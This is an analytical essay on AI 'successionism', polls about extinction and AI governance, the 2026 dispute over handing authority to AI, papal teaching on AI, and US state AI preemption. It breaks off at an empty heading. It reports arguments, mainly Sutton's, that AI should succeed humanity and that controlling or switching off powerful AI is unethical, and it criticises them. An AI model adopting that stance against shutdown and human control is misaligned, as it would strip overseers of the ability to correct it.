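People in the AI industry often express something closer to fatalism. In an October 2026 lecture, Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, said the industry has a "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force in society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people expect this because it seems inevitable to them, not because they think it is good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with a man at a leading AI company who expected a superintelligent AI to rule over humanity. He called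 this "not my preferred outcome", but he thought nobody could prevent it and was more afraid of everyone dying.

### The case for a successor

The best-known advocate of succession is Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in his field. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave an argument in four steps:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
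2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, but will go on to build superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Sutton argues in four steps that power will pass to AI, or to humans augmented by AI. These steps support only a prediction. Patel accepted all four without sharing Sutton's enthusiasm, and Sutton himself said the outcome could be good or bad.

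He gives separate reasons for welcoming it. He thinks building a mind would be a triumph, because people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own. He sees designed beings as the universe's fourth great stage, after stars, planets and life. People can choose, he says, to regard AIs as their offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified. He also thinks humanity's record is poor enough to justify being open to change.

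Sutton doubts that humans should try to control such beings. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a talk in which he argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* essay in which he compares AI to a child and asks whether a parent would want a button to turn the child off. When asked in the essay whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he replied, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA".

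Daniel Faggella, the founder of the AI research company Emerj, argues from what is valuable rather than what is likely. Shapiro (2026), who used to believe Faggella's argument, summarises it in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*. Its central idea is "potentia", which Shapiro takes to mean something like the spark of life. The argument seems to be that potentia makes life valuable, that humans have more of it than simpler animals, and that machines could have far more than humans. Faggella concludes that people have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

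Faggella would accept only a "worthy successor" to humans, an idea described in TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*. In a January interview for NonZero Newsletter (2026), he discussed the traits such a successor would need and the kinds of succession to avoid. Someone with this view has a reason to support safety testing, because a race between companies could produce an unworthy successor. TechTarget reports that Faggella wants the right amount of AI regulation. By contrast, Sutton says in *The future of AI*, a talk abstract, that people should avoid "centralized control based on fear/safety". People who hold the succession view may therefore disagree about whether to support rules for AI.

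In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) argues that the label hides a larger group in Silicon Valley who want to become something other than human rather than be replaced by machines. They hope to do this by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. Sutton's prediction covers both being replaced and becoming something else. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 AIMS survey, 59% of Americans opposed mind uploading and 72% supported a global ban on robot-human hybrids.

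### Does evolution make it good?

Even if AI is the next step in evolution, it may not be a good one. Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, which is why there are wasps whose larvae eat caterpillars alive. Patel made a similar point about Sutton's idea of AI as our offspring. If people knew that the next generation would be Nazis, they would not want to hand over power to them, even though the Nazis would be human and their own descendants.

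Sutton's abstract describes AI as the inevitable next step in the universe's development, "in which case it should be embraced". But inevitability alone is not a reason to embrace something, since death is also inevitable and people still pay doctors to postpone it.

A successionist can drop the appeal to evolution and argue that AIs would be better than humans, perhaps because they would be wiser, kinder or happier. This argument is stronger, but it depends on whether machines can have experiences. If they cannot, a galaxy full of them could have nobody to enjoy what they built. Americans in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues were far from certain that machines will have experiences this century. Even if AIs could live wonderful lives, that would be a reason to create them, not for humans to disappear. A case for replacement also has to show that humans and AIs could not live side by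 side, or that a world with both would be worse than one with only AIs.

Another objection is that engineering is not natural selection. In nature, organisms vary, some leave more offspring than others, and their traits spread without anyone choosing them. An AI company decides what to train a system to do, how to test it and whether to release it. Sutton accepts this difference, since he describes AI as a shift from a world of replication to a world of design. But calling the result evolution makes it sound as if nobody had a choice. Designers are responsible for what they design, just as dog breeders are responsible for pugs that struggle to breathe.

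The best defence of the comparison with evolution is that competition selects which AI systems spread. Cautious companies may lose customers and investors, so the systems that spread will be the ones that sell, whatever any single engineer wanted. There is a lot of truth in this, but laws help to determine what sells. If a regulator keeps untested systems off the market, the systems that spread will be those that pass the tests. On this view, regulation influences what AI evolves into without stopping its evolution.

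Sutton also told Patel that change should be voluntary, not imposed on people. By that standard, it matters a great deal whether most people would agree to a successor.

### How people judge human extinction

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) studied how 2,507 people in Britain and the United States think about human extinction. They asked participants to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Anyone who thinks extinction is uniquely bad should see a bigger difference between the second and third outcomes than between the first and second, because humanity could recover from the second but not the third.

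Schubert and colleagues found that participants thought people should prevent human extinction, but most did not think it uniquely bad. They saw a bigger difference between no catastrophe and one that kills 80% of people than between that catastrophe and extinction. They focused on the immediate deaths and suffering. More of them judged extinction uniquely bad when the victims were an animal species, or when the catastrophe did less direct harm, for example by making everyone infertile instead of killing them. They also judged it uniquely bad when it meant that humanity would miss out on an extremely good future.

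These results suggest that the public would not necessarily find a painless replacement easier to accept. Without violent deaths, more people notice what is lost when a species ends. A successionist could still argue from the last result that if people mind extinction more when it destroys a good future, they might mind it less if AIs went on to have that future. The experiment did not test this, because the good future it described belonged to humans.

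Researchers could test this by adding an outcome in which humanity dies out but leaves behind conscious, flourishing AIs. If people judged this nearly as bad as ordinary extinction, they would see the AIs as little consolation. If they judged it much better, the succession view might have more potential support than its small following suggests.

### Why some Americans rejected the extinction warning

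In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American research organisation, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. People who would welcome replacement by AI have a reason to disagree with it. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a 2023 survey of 1,101 Americans on whether they agreed with the statement and why. The researchers sorted the comments from the 342 who disagreed into themes, and a comment could fit more than one.

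| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

The reasons include neither "It is just evolution" nor "God will not let it happen". The closest published comment, "It is inevitable whatever AI becomes", is fatalistic.

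The last theme in the table, evolution, came from only two people. If more had mentioned it, the researchers would probably have said so. Two people would be 0.6% of those who disagreed and about 0.2% of everyone surveyed.

The true share could be higher. The participants were online volunteers, and Rethink Priorities did not weight their answers to match the population. The mention of pandemics and nuclear war probably led many people to write about other problems, and some may have been embarrassed to say that they wouldn't mind if humanity ended. More people might also support the idea if asked directly, just as far more people agree that God would protect the Earth than mention it when explaining their doubts about climate change. But in 2023, at least, the idea seems to have played almost no part in why ordinary Americans dismissed the warning.

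### Would people let AI govern?

Two recent polls asked about AI making decisions for society. The one with the more startling results came from the Heartland Institute, a think tank that campaigns for free markets and smaller government, and the polling company Rasmussen Reports. They surveyed 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39 in 2025. The Christian Post's *Survey* reports support for three proposals:

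- 41% supported giving an advanced AI system "authority to control public policymaking decisions".
- 36% supported letting AI control people's individual and family rights, such as those concerning speech, religion and property.
- 35% supported letting AI control the world's largest militaries in order to reduce deaths in war.

Heartland's researchers called the results "stunning" and saw signs of an "AI strong man mentality" among younger Americans. The poll's wording makes such a strong conclusion doubtful. The military proposal included a large benefit, fewer deaths in war, that many people would want whatever the method. "Control" over policymaking could mean anything from setting a budget to replacing Congress. Among conservatives, 55% supported the policymaking proposal, but some may have just liked the idea of fewer bureaucrats, though this is a guess. The poll also included nobody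 over 39, so it cannot show that young people are more willing than older people to let AI govern.

The other poll, a Blue Rose Research survey of slightly more than 2,000 American adults, gives a very different impression. Teslo (2026) reports it in *Building an unpopular world*, an essay that criticises the AI industry's visions of the future. In the survey, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67% had a negative view of a future run by AI, 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing.

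The two polls do not necessarily conflict. People aged 18 to 39 make up a little under two-fifths of American adults, so 41% of them is about 15% of all adults. They could all be among the 32% who did not tell Blue Rose that humans should make all major decisions. The wording probably also matters, because it is easier to support a specific proposal with a stated purpose than a world run by machines.

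Neither set of questions was about replacement, and handing over decisions is not the same as accepting it. A voter might want AI to manage the pension system because she thinks it would do a better job for her grandchildren, which assumes that she will have some. There are at least three positions here, and people often confuse them:

| Position | Who governs? | What happens to humans? |
|---|---|---|
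| AI should do particular tasks, such as driving | Humans | They benefit from the work |
| AI should govern society (handover) | AI | They survive, and AI looks after them |
| AI should succeed humanity (the succession view) | AI | They may die out, and this is acceptable |

Handover could still lead to replacement even if nobody wanted it. People who had given up every important decision would find it hard to take control back if the AI's goals turned out to conflict with theirs. Opponents of succession therefore have a reason to be wary of handover too, but people who support handover in a poll don't necessarily support succession.

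### The dispute of November 2026

AI executives argued publicly in November 2026 about handing authority over to AI. Mills (2026) wrote in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, a report for the news website Axios, that some employees of the AI company Anthropic thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Mills's sources were unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions.

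Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Supporters of this idea argue that it makes sense for people to drive less once statistics show that driverless cars are safer than human drivers. But Amodei had also said there would be many cases in which humans should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

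Executives at rival companies had already spoken against handing society over to AI, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not be okay with such a "handover", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, made a religious argument, citing the Book of Genesis and saying God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". Believers could reject replacement on similar grounds because they think God made humans in his image.

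Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), published in Newsweek, reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted humans to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and distinguished between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a task such as designing a cancer drug. He also said companies might need to slow or stop some uses of AI, including its use to develop more powerful AI without enough human supervision.

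A second article by Mills, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), reports that Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Axios stood by its original report, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

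His distinction is real, and most of the remarks that Mills cited are about particular tasks. An exception is a 2024 essay in which he described an economy where AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought made sense to reward in humans. That would be close to governing, though he presented it as only one possibility. By the end of the month, the companies' public positions were quite similar. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also said it was imperative to keep building smarter AI.

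None of these executives argued in the dispute that AI should replace humanity. Elon Musk had come closest in October, when he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts up a computer's main system. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took this to mean that machines should replace humans. Musk didn't say in the post whether humans would still be around.

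### Voters and developers

The succession view probably matters much more among developers than among the public. Hardly anyone in the 2023 survey seems to have given it as a reason for ignoring the risk of extinction, and most Americans in the 2026 poll rejected even a world in which AI rules and humans survive. Campaigners for AI regulation would gain little by arguing against the view with voters, because so few of them appear to hold it.

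There is no good count of how many developers hold this view either. Teslo has overheard people in San Francisco say it would be fine for humans to disappear if something better took their place, but does not think this is a common position even there. Shapiro calls its supporters a small but growing group. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, repeats Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. No survey is cited for that figure, and supporting handover is a different belief from seeing the replacement of humans by AI as evolution.

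But a developer's opinion can matter far more than a voter's. If 1% of voters would accept human extinction, they would be outvoted, but the head of a leading AI company who held that view could decide how carefully to test a system that might cause extinction. Warnings about extinction would not necessarily change that person's mind. This is an argument for making safety testing a legal duty, because a law applies to companies whether or not their leaders want humanity to survive.

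## Two papal letters, on climate in 2015 and AI in 2026

Pope Leo XIV opposes the succession view. In May 2026 he wrote in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical on AI, that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed" (quoted in Beecher Local's *Pope's AI warnings match Americans' responses; Cabinet reaction mixed*). An encyclical is a letter in which a pope sets out teaching for the clergy and members of the Catholic Church. About one American adult in five is Catholic, so the letter could affect support for AI rules if a pope can change what people think about a dangerous technology.

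The best evidence comes from an earlier letter, *Laudato Si'*, which Pope Francis published on 18 June 2015. It called climate change one of the main challenges facing humanity and asked for policies to cut emissions drastically. Several research teams surveyed Americans before and after its release, and they disagree about its effects.

### Before and after *Laudato Si'*

Researchers at Yale and George Mason universities asked the same people about global warming in the spring of 2015 and again in October, a few weeks after Francis visited the United States. The panel had 905 people, according to Commonweal. The figures in the table come from National Catholic Reporter.

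| Share in October 2015 (change since spring) | All adults | Catholics |
|---|---|---|
| Think global warming is happening | 66% (+4) | 74% (+10) |
| Are concerned about it | about 60% (+8) | about 60% (+11) |
| Think it will harm the world's poor | 61% (+12) | 62% (+20) |
| Have heard of the encyclical | 19% (+14) | 24% (+16) |

*The Francis Effect* (2015), from George Mason University's Center for Climate Change Communication, concludes that the Pope's teaching contributed to the rise in public engagement. The figures don't support a stronger claim. Concern rose by 8 points overall and 11 among Catholics. If a fifth of the panel was Catholic, it rose by about (8 − 0.2 × 11) ÷ 0.8 ≈ 7 points among everyone else, only four fewer than among Catholics. With about 180 Catholics in the panel, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. Either Francis worried non-Catholics almost as much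 as Catholics, or something else worried everybody that year. A University of Michigan and Muhlenberg College survey of 911 adults in September found that drought and the weather were also influencing opinion.

People's own accounts of the Pope's influence are weak evidence that he changed their views. According to Religion News Service (2015), 6% of Catholics said he had influenced their views a lot, 6% some and 23% a little. Yet only 4% of Catholics said their views on global warming had changed in the past year. Most of those who reported an influence probably meant that he had strengthened an opinion they already held.

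Schonfeld and Winter-Levy (2020), in *Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States?*, went back to the same panel and looked at Catholics who attend church at least once a week, since they were the most likely to hear about the letter and to take it seriously. They measured support for action on a scale from 1 to 5 and report a statistically significant effect of 0.27 points. That number is easy to misread. It is the extra change that went with weekly attendance among Catholics, compared with the change that went with it among everyone else. Adding up the published coefficients gives the differences between groups:

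- Support rose 0.20 points more among weekly attenders than among other Catholics.
- It rose 0.16 points more among them than among non-Catholics who attend weekly.
- It rose only 0.09 points more among them than among non-Catholics who do not.

Practising Catholics moved only a little towards the Pope's position. Schonfeld and Winter-Levy also found that support for action rose mainly among people who became surer that global warming was happening, and hardly at all among those who only came to see it as a religious issue. If that holds for AI, a pope would do more for regulation by convincing Catholics that the danger is real than by telling them they have a duty to act. But Francis could point to "a very solid scientific consensus" on climate, whereas experts disagree far more about whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

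The letter may have had a more useful effect on people who were already convinced. Myers, Roser-Renouf and colleagues (2017), in *Exposure to the Pope's Climate Change Message Activated Convinced Americans to Take*, note that support for national climate policies changed only slightly over those months. But among people who were already very concerned, those who had heard more of the Pope's message became more willing to join a campaign and more likely to reward companies for acting on the climate. The result for contacting government officials was in the same direction but not statistically significant. People reported their own exposure and actions, and someone who exaggerates one may exaggerate the other. Still, supporters of a nuclear freeze in the 1980s were numerous and mostly inactive, and supporters of AI rules may be too. A religious leader who got a few of them to act could matter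 more than one who raised majority support by a point or two.

### Conservative Catholics and the Pope's credibility

In 2015, 62% of Catholic Democrats but only 24% of Catholic Republicans believed that humans were warming the planet. The letter therefore forced conservative Catholics to disagree with either their Pope or their political allies. Jeb Bush, a Catholic running for the Republican presidential nomination, said he did not get his economic policy from the Pope.

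Li, Hilgard and colleagues (2016), in *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?*, tested whether ordinary Catholics did the same. They interviewed 1,381 people by phone in the week before the letter came out and another 1,374 in the two weeks after it, with extra Catholics in both samples. On average, people who had heard of the letter were as concerned about climate change as people who had not. But among Catholics and non-Catholics alike, liberals who had heard of it were more concerned than other liberals, and conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned than other conservatives.

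Conservative Catholics who knew about the letter also rated Francis as less credible on climate change than those who did not, while liberal Catholics who knew about it rated him as more credible. These effects are small, though they look like a backlash and many people have read them that way. Conservatism had a coefficient of −0.32 for concern, and knowing about the letter steepened that slope by only 0.11. Judging by the coefficients for credibility, Catholics also seem to have divided less sharply over Francis than non-Catholics did.

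The people who had heard of the papal letter in June 2015 were mostly those who followed politics closely, and they tend to hold stronger opinions anyway. To check whether the letter itself had polarised opinion, Li and colleagues used 602 people whom they had interviewed both before and after its release. The 175 who learned of the letter between the two interviews did not become significantly more polarised about the climate, but they seemed to adjust their view of the Pope to fit their politics. Most likely, conservatives kept their opinion of climate change and lowered their opinion of Francis as a guide to it.

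*Pope's encyclical boosted his credibility on climate change, especially among liberals* (2017), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, summarises a separate study of the same 602 people by Asheley Landrum and colleagues. They found that the letter had no direct effect on how serious people thought climate change was, but that it had an indirect one. Knowing about the letter raised the Pope's credibility, mainly among liberals (Landrum said he had "excited his base"), and people who found him more credible were more concerned about climate change.

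The second half of that chain is doubtful. People who already worry about the climate will probably consider a pope credible if he agrees with them, so their concern may explain their view of him. The study also found no difference in how credible the pope seemed to Catholics who knew about the letter and those who did not. That fits with Li's results if his credibility rose among liberal Catholics and fell by a similar amount among conservative ones.

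### Does the Pope's name help?

Experiments can separate the Pope's influence from that of the news about him, which is hard to do with surveys. In *The Lasting Effects of Pope Francis' Climate Change Edict*, Jacobs describes an online experiment that Jonathon Schuldt of Cornell University and colleagues ran with 1,212 American adults in May 2016, almost a year after the letter. Before answering the questions, half of the participants saw a photograph of Francis and said how familiar they were with his views on climate change. The other half went straight to the questions.

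| Share who agreed | Saw the Pope | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change is a moral issue (everyone) | 51% | 46% |
| Climate change is a moral issue (Republicans) | 39% | 30% |
| I feel responsible for contributing to it (everyone) | 52% | 48% |
| I feel responsible for contributing to it (Democrats) | 64% | 56% |
| I feel responsible for contributing to it (Republicans) | 36% | 36% |

The shift among Republicans is encouraging for religious campaigners. But with about 600 people in each half, a simple comparison of percentages has a margin of error of almost six points, so the true effect on the moral question could be close to zero or as high as ten points. The photograph also came with no argument, so it could only remind people of what they had already heard, and it worked better on those who knew more about the Pope's views. These questions were not about policy either, and a Republican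 can think that climate change is a moral issue and still oppose a carbon tax.

An Italian experiment did ask people to support a policy. In Mrchkovska, Dolšak and Prakash (2023), *Pope Francis, climate message, and meat tax*, 1,200 people read a newspaper-style article about the emissions from meat, which included a moral appeal. The article attributed the appeal to Francis for a third of them, to a philosophy professor for another third, and to no one for the rest. The researchers then asked whether people would give €20 to a group campaigning for a tax on meat. Naming the Pope made no difference, even among Catholics. Very religious people were more willing to give than others, but slightly less so when the appeal came from the Pope.

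This is the clearest test of the messenger's effect, because the moral argument was the same each time. It was also a hard test, because a meat tax, unlike an audit of an AI company, would cost Italians money whenever they bought meat.

Myrick and Comfort (2019), in *The Pope, Politics, and Climate Change*, found that Catholic Democrats supported climate policy more strongly after reading a news story that featured the Pope, but Catholic independents supported it less. Only 415 people took part, so each of these groups must have been small, and neither result is secure.

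Much of the disagreement between the American studies comes from timing. Li's and Landrum's teams finished their interviews by 2 July 2015, two weeks after the letter came out, when few Catholics had heard about it at Mass and conservative commentators were attacking it. The Yale and George Mason team waited until October, after Francis had toured the country to friendly coverage. The longer wait gave the message time to spread, but drought and other news could also have changed people's minds in that time. An early effect can also vanish. In June 2015, YouGov found that the letter had shifted some Catholics' views about as much as a government report on record temperatures had in January, and warned that the report's effect had soon disappeared.

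The remaining differences between the findings come from what the researchers measured. It seems easier for a pope to persuade people that an issue is moral than to change how serious they think it is, and hardest to win their support for a particular policy, which is what AI safety regulation needs.

### What Pope Leo says about AI

*Magnifica Humanitas* runs to more than 42,000 words. Leo welcomes technology that relieves suffering, so long as people keep their capacity for relationships and love, and he does not oppose AI. But he calls for the "disarming" of AI, on the model of nuclear disarmament, and warns against automating decisions in war and against prejudiced algorithms in health care, employment and security. He wants governments, schools and families to protect young people from the constant stimulation of digital media.

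He rejects the idea that machines could have inner lives, writing that AI systems "do not feel joy or pain" and do not know from within what love or responsibility mean (quoted in Scanlon, *Poll*). A Catholic who accepts this has a reason to reject the succession view, since the best argument for that view depends on machines having experiences worth having.

Leo returned to the subject on 30 October, in a speech to AI scientists at a meeting organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life. The official text is *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026). *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026), by the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who was in the audience, reproduces part of it. Leo first said that the future of AI "is not pre-determined" but depends on human choices, so people have a responsibility to guide AI, change it and, when necessary, reject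 some of its uses. He cited two paragraphs of the encyclical in support. He also criticised people who see AI merely as a race to be won.

That directly denies technological fatalism, and it may be the most useful point in either letter for supporters of regulation. In Kane and Perry's experiment on climate change, an article saying that humans control the Earth's future had more influence than one saying that God does. Leo told believers much the same about AI, and he has far more religious authority than an article invented for an experiment. Nobody has tested whether believers find his message convincing.

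Other parts of the speech are relevant to particular laws. InfoVaticana's *León XIV advierte sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that he warned against giving AI systems rights or legal personhood, and wanted humans to keep control of decisions about life, freedom and the use of force. If an AI system were a legal person, a company could try to blame it for the damage it caused. He said that the people who develop AI must answer for what it does, which is the principle behind liability laws. According to the Associated Press's *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026), he thought the most urgent task was to find international institutions that can put ethical principles into practice.

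People who share these principles can still disagree about laws. Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic who once worked in Silicon Valley, said the encyclical sounded "very profound", though the administration he serves in has favoured deregulation. Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, more or less dismissed it as "editorializing".

### How Americans see Leo

A pope's letter can persuade only people willing to listen to him. PRRI's *One Year In, Pope Leo XIV Reveals Political Divides Among U.S. Catholics* compares favourable views of Leo with favourable views of Francis in 2015.

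| Group | Favourable to Francis, 2015 | Favourable to Leo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All Americans | 67% | 56% |
| All Catholics | 90% | 71% |
| White Catholics | 90% | 75% |
| Hispanic Catholics | 91% | 64% |
| Catholic Democrats | 95% | 79% |
| Catholic independents | 85% | 73% |
| Catholic Republicans | 90% | 67% |

Leo's rating is lower partly because some Catholics had not heard of him, including 14% of Hispanic Catholics and 4% of white Catholics. Among those who had, about 74% of Hispanic and 78% of white Catholics liked him, so most of the gap between the two groups disappears.

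Leo may find it hard to win over conservatives. Nine in ten Catholic Republicans liked Francis in 2015, yet many conservative Catholics still discounted what he said about the climate. Leo starts 23 points lower among Catholic Republicans. He has criticised the war in Iran and the treatment of migrants, and President Trump has attacked him publicly. Of the Catholics who view Leo favourably, 67% view Trump unfavourably, compared with 40% of those who view Leo unfavourably. Some Republicans may therefore reject Leo's advice on AI because of his quarrel with Trump over other issues.

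AI puts conservative Catholics in a much less awkward position than climate change did. The share of Americans who think AI is advancing too quickly differs by only five percentage points between the parties, so a Republican can agree with the Pope about AI without breaking with her friends. This is the main reason to expect a smaller backlash than in 2015.

PRRI's analysis is about Catholics, so the best evidence on evangelicals comes from an older survey, conducted by Michigan and Muhlenberg in 2015. In that survey, 46% of evangelicals supported Francis's call for action on climate change and 33% opposed it, while 69% of Catholics supported it. Among evangelicals, 18% said his stand had improved their opinion of him and 10% said it had worsened it. Evangelicals can therefore be receptive to a pope's appeal, though less so than Catholics. They have no obligation to accept his teaching, and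 their own pastors are probably better placed to persuade them.

Leo is popular among the wider public. In an Economist/YouGov poll that ended on 1 June, days after the encyclical came out, his net favourability (the share who liked him minus the share who disliked him) was +37. Scanlon reports that no other public figure in the poll did as well and that Trump was at −17.

### Agreement is not persuasion

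Scanlon also reports that 83% of Americans in this poll agreed with the Pope that AI lacks experience and feeling, and that 61% agreed with him about using it for good. His views were already close to most people's, but YouGov had not told respondents whose words they were reading, so the poll does not measure his influence.

Other surveys from before the letter suggest the same. In September 2025, more than half of the 1,005 adults in an Elon University survey expected AI to do more harm than good over ten years to human capacities such as empathy and moral judgement. Ignitum Today's *New Research from the American Beliefs Study Offers Insight into Catholic Views* describes a March 2026 survey of 1,500 Americans, about 315 of them Catholic. The Catholics liked the idea of parishes using AI for newsletters and translation, but were less keen where it seemed to replace human contact. The company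 behind the survey sells software to churches and did not ask about regulation, so the results are weak evidence about policy, but they do show that some Catholics held a view much like Leo's two months before he published it.

A poll taken after the letter cannot show that it changed minds unless there is something to compare it with, and even then the comparison can mislead. In a YouGov poll of 9–11 May, 71% of Americans said AI was advancing too fast. In the poll that began on 29 May, after the letter, the figure was 65%. This drop is poor evidence that Leo made people less worried about AI, because the questions were only similar, the samples were different, and much else happened in those weeks. A six-point rise would have been equally poor evidence that he made them more worried. The same caution applies to a June poll in which 77% of registered voters told Fox News that it was extremely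 or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation.

### How to measure the letter's effect

There seems to be no panel study or experiment on *Magnifica Humanitas* yet, but the data for a panel study may already exist. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed the same Americans about AI twice in 2026, about four months apart. If the second round took place in June and July, the first came before the letter. If Annenberg also recorded respondents' religion, researchers could compare how much the views of Catholics and other people changed between the rounds, as Schonfeld and Winter-Levy did for 2015.

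About 250 of the 1,241 people in the panel would be Catholic, enough to detect a shift of roughly 0.17 standard deviations compared with everyone else. If a quarter of those Catholics attend church weekly, a shift among weekly attenders would have to be about 0.3 standard deviations to be detectable. The change in 2015 was smaller, so the panel would probably miss another change of that size.

An experiment would be more informative. Researchers would randomly assign people to four groups:

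| Group | What people read |
|---|---|
| 1 | An argument for making AI companies test their systems, with Leo named as its author |
| 2 | The same argument in the same words, with no author |
| 3 | The same argument, with a computer scientist named as its author |
| 4 | An article on another subject |

The difference between the second and fourth groups measures the effect of the argument, and the difference between the first and second measures what the Pope's name adds. The third group shows whether any authority would be as effective. The argument would have to be one Leo has actually made, so that nobody is misled about his views. Participants would then answer the same questions as in the proposed experiment on claims that AI is inevitable.

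To detect a difference of five percentage points, each group would have to be as large as in that experiment, or roughly 6,300 people in all. The result for Catholic Republicans would be the most interesting, since the Pope and their party may disagree. They make up only a small share of adults, so the researchers would have to recruit extra Catholic Republicans. About 390 of them in each group would be enough to detect a difference of ten points. A second interview a few months later would show whether any change had lasted, unlike the shift that followed the American bishops' 1983 letter on nuclear weapons.

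Even a good experiment of this kind would miss the way most Catholics are supposed to encounter a papal letter, which is through their parish. In July 2015, 40% of American Catholics had heard of *Laudato Si'*, and 23% of those had heard about it at Mass, or about 9% of all American Catholics. The American bishops may do better this time. In USCCB's *Archbishop Coakley Welcomes Pope Leo XIV's Encyclical, Magnifica Humanitas*, their president says they have asked their doctrine committee to lead their work on AI. A diocese could help test the influence of parishes by giving a randomly chosen half of them a sermon and discussion materials on the encyclical, and giving the other half the same six months later. Surveys of parishioners in between would show whether hearing about AI from a priest they know changes their views more than reading about the Pope in the news.

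## Religious conservatives and state AI laws in the United States

Congress has passed no general AI safety law, so most American rules on AI come from the states. Since 2025, Republican leaders in Congress and the White House have repeatedly tried to block those rules through preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Many religious leaders opposed these attempts, including conservatives who usually support President Trump. The dispute shows what religious groups ask for when a specific law is being decided, though a leader's stated position is weak evidence of what church members think.

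### From the moratorium to the midterms

In 2025, Republicans added a moratorium on state AI regulation to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large budget bill. The moratorium would have stopped states from regulating AI without replacing their rules with federal ones, and a later version also threatened states' broadband funding. The Senate rejected it 99 to 1, as Matsui (2025), a Democratic congresswoman, and other members of Congress reminded their leaders that November.

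By then, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise was interested in reviving preemption by adding it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. State attorneys general from both parties objected. According to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025), they feared that states would be unable to respond quickly to new dangers, such as scams, chatbots that feed delusions, and AI tools that behave inappropriately with children. This attempt also failed.

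In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told his advisers to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework to Congress. David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said the order was necessary to block "woke" rules from Democratic states. The White House promised to leave child safety laws alone. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the order could not replace an act of Congress.

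A bill in Utah, a reliably Republican state, soon tested the White House's promise. HB 286 was meant to make developers of the most advanced AI models, known as frontier models, publish their plans for reducing harm to children and the public. Early in 2026 the White House sent Republican legislators a one-sentence memo calling the bill "unfixable". *Utah Poll* (2026), an article from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that promotes marriage and family life, accused the White House of breaking its word. But the bill covered more than child safety, so the White House could say that its promise did not apply.

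Supporters of preemption reasonably argue that a company selling one chatbot to the whole country would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) asked Congress to override certain state laws only temporarily, while it worked on a lasting national framework. But Congress might never finish the framework, or might make it weaker than the state laws it replaced.

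In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, drafted a compromise bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

As of December 2026, companies still face a patchwork of state AI laws. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork to remain after the election but thinks a federal standard is now possible. Trahan's part in the June draft suggests that some Democrats would accept preemption in return for federal rules, so the dispute is likely to continue.

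### What religious leaders asked for

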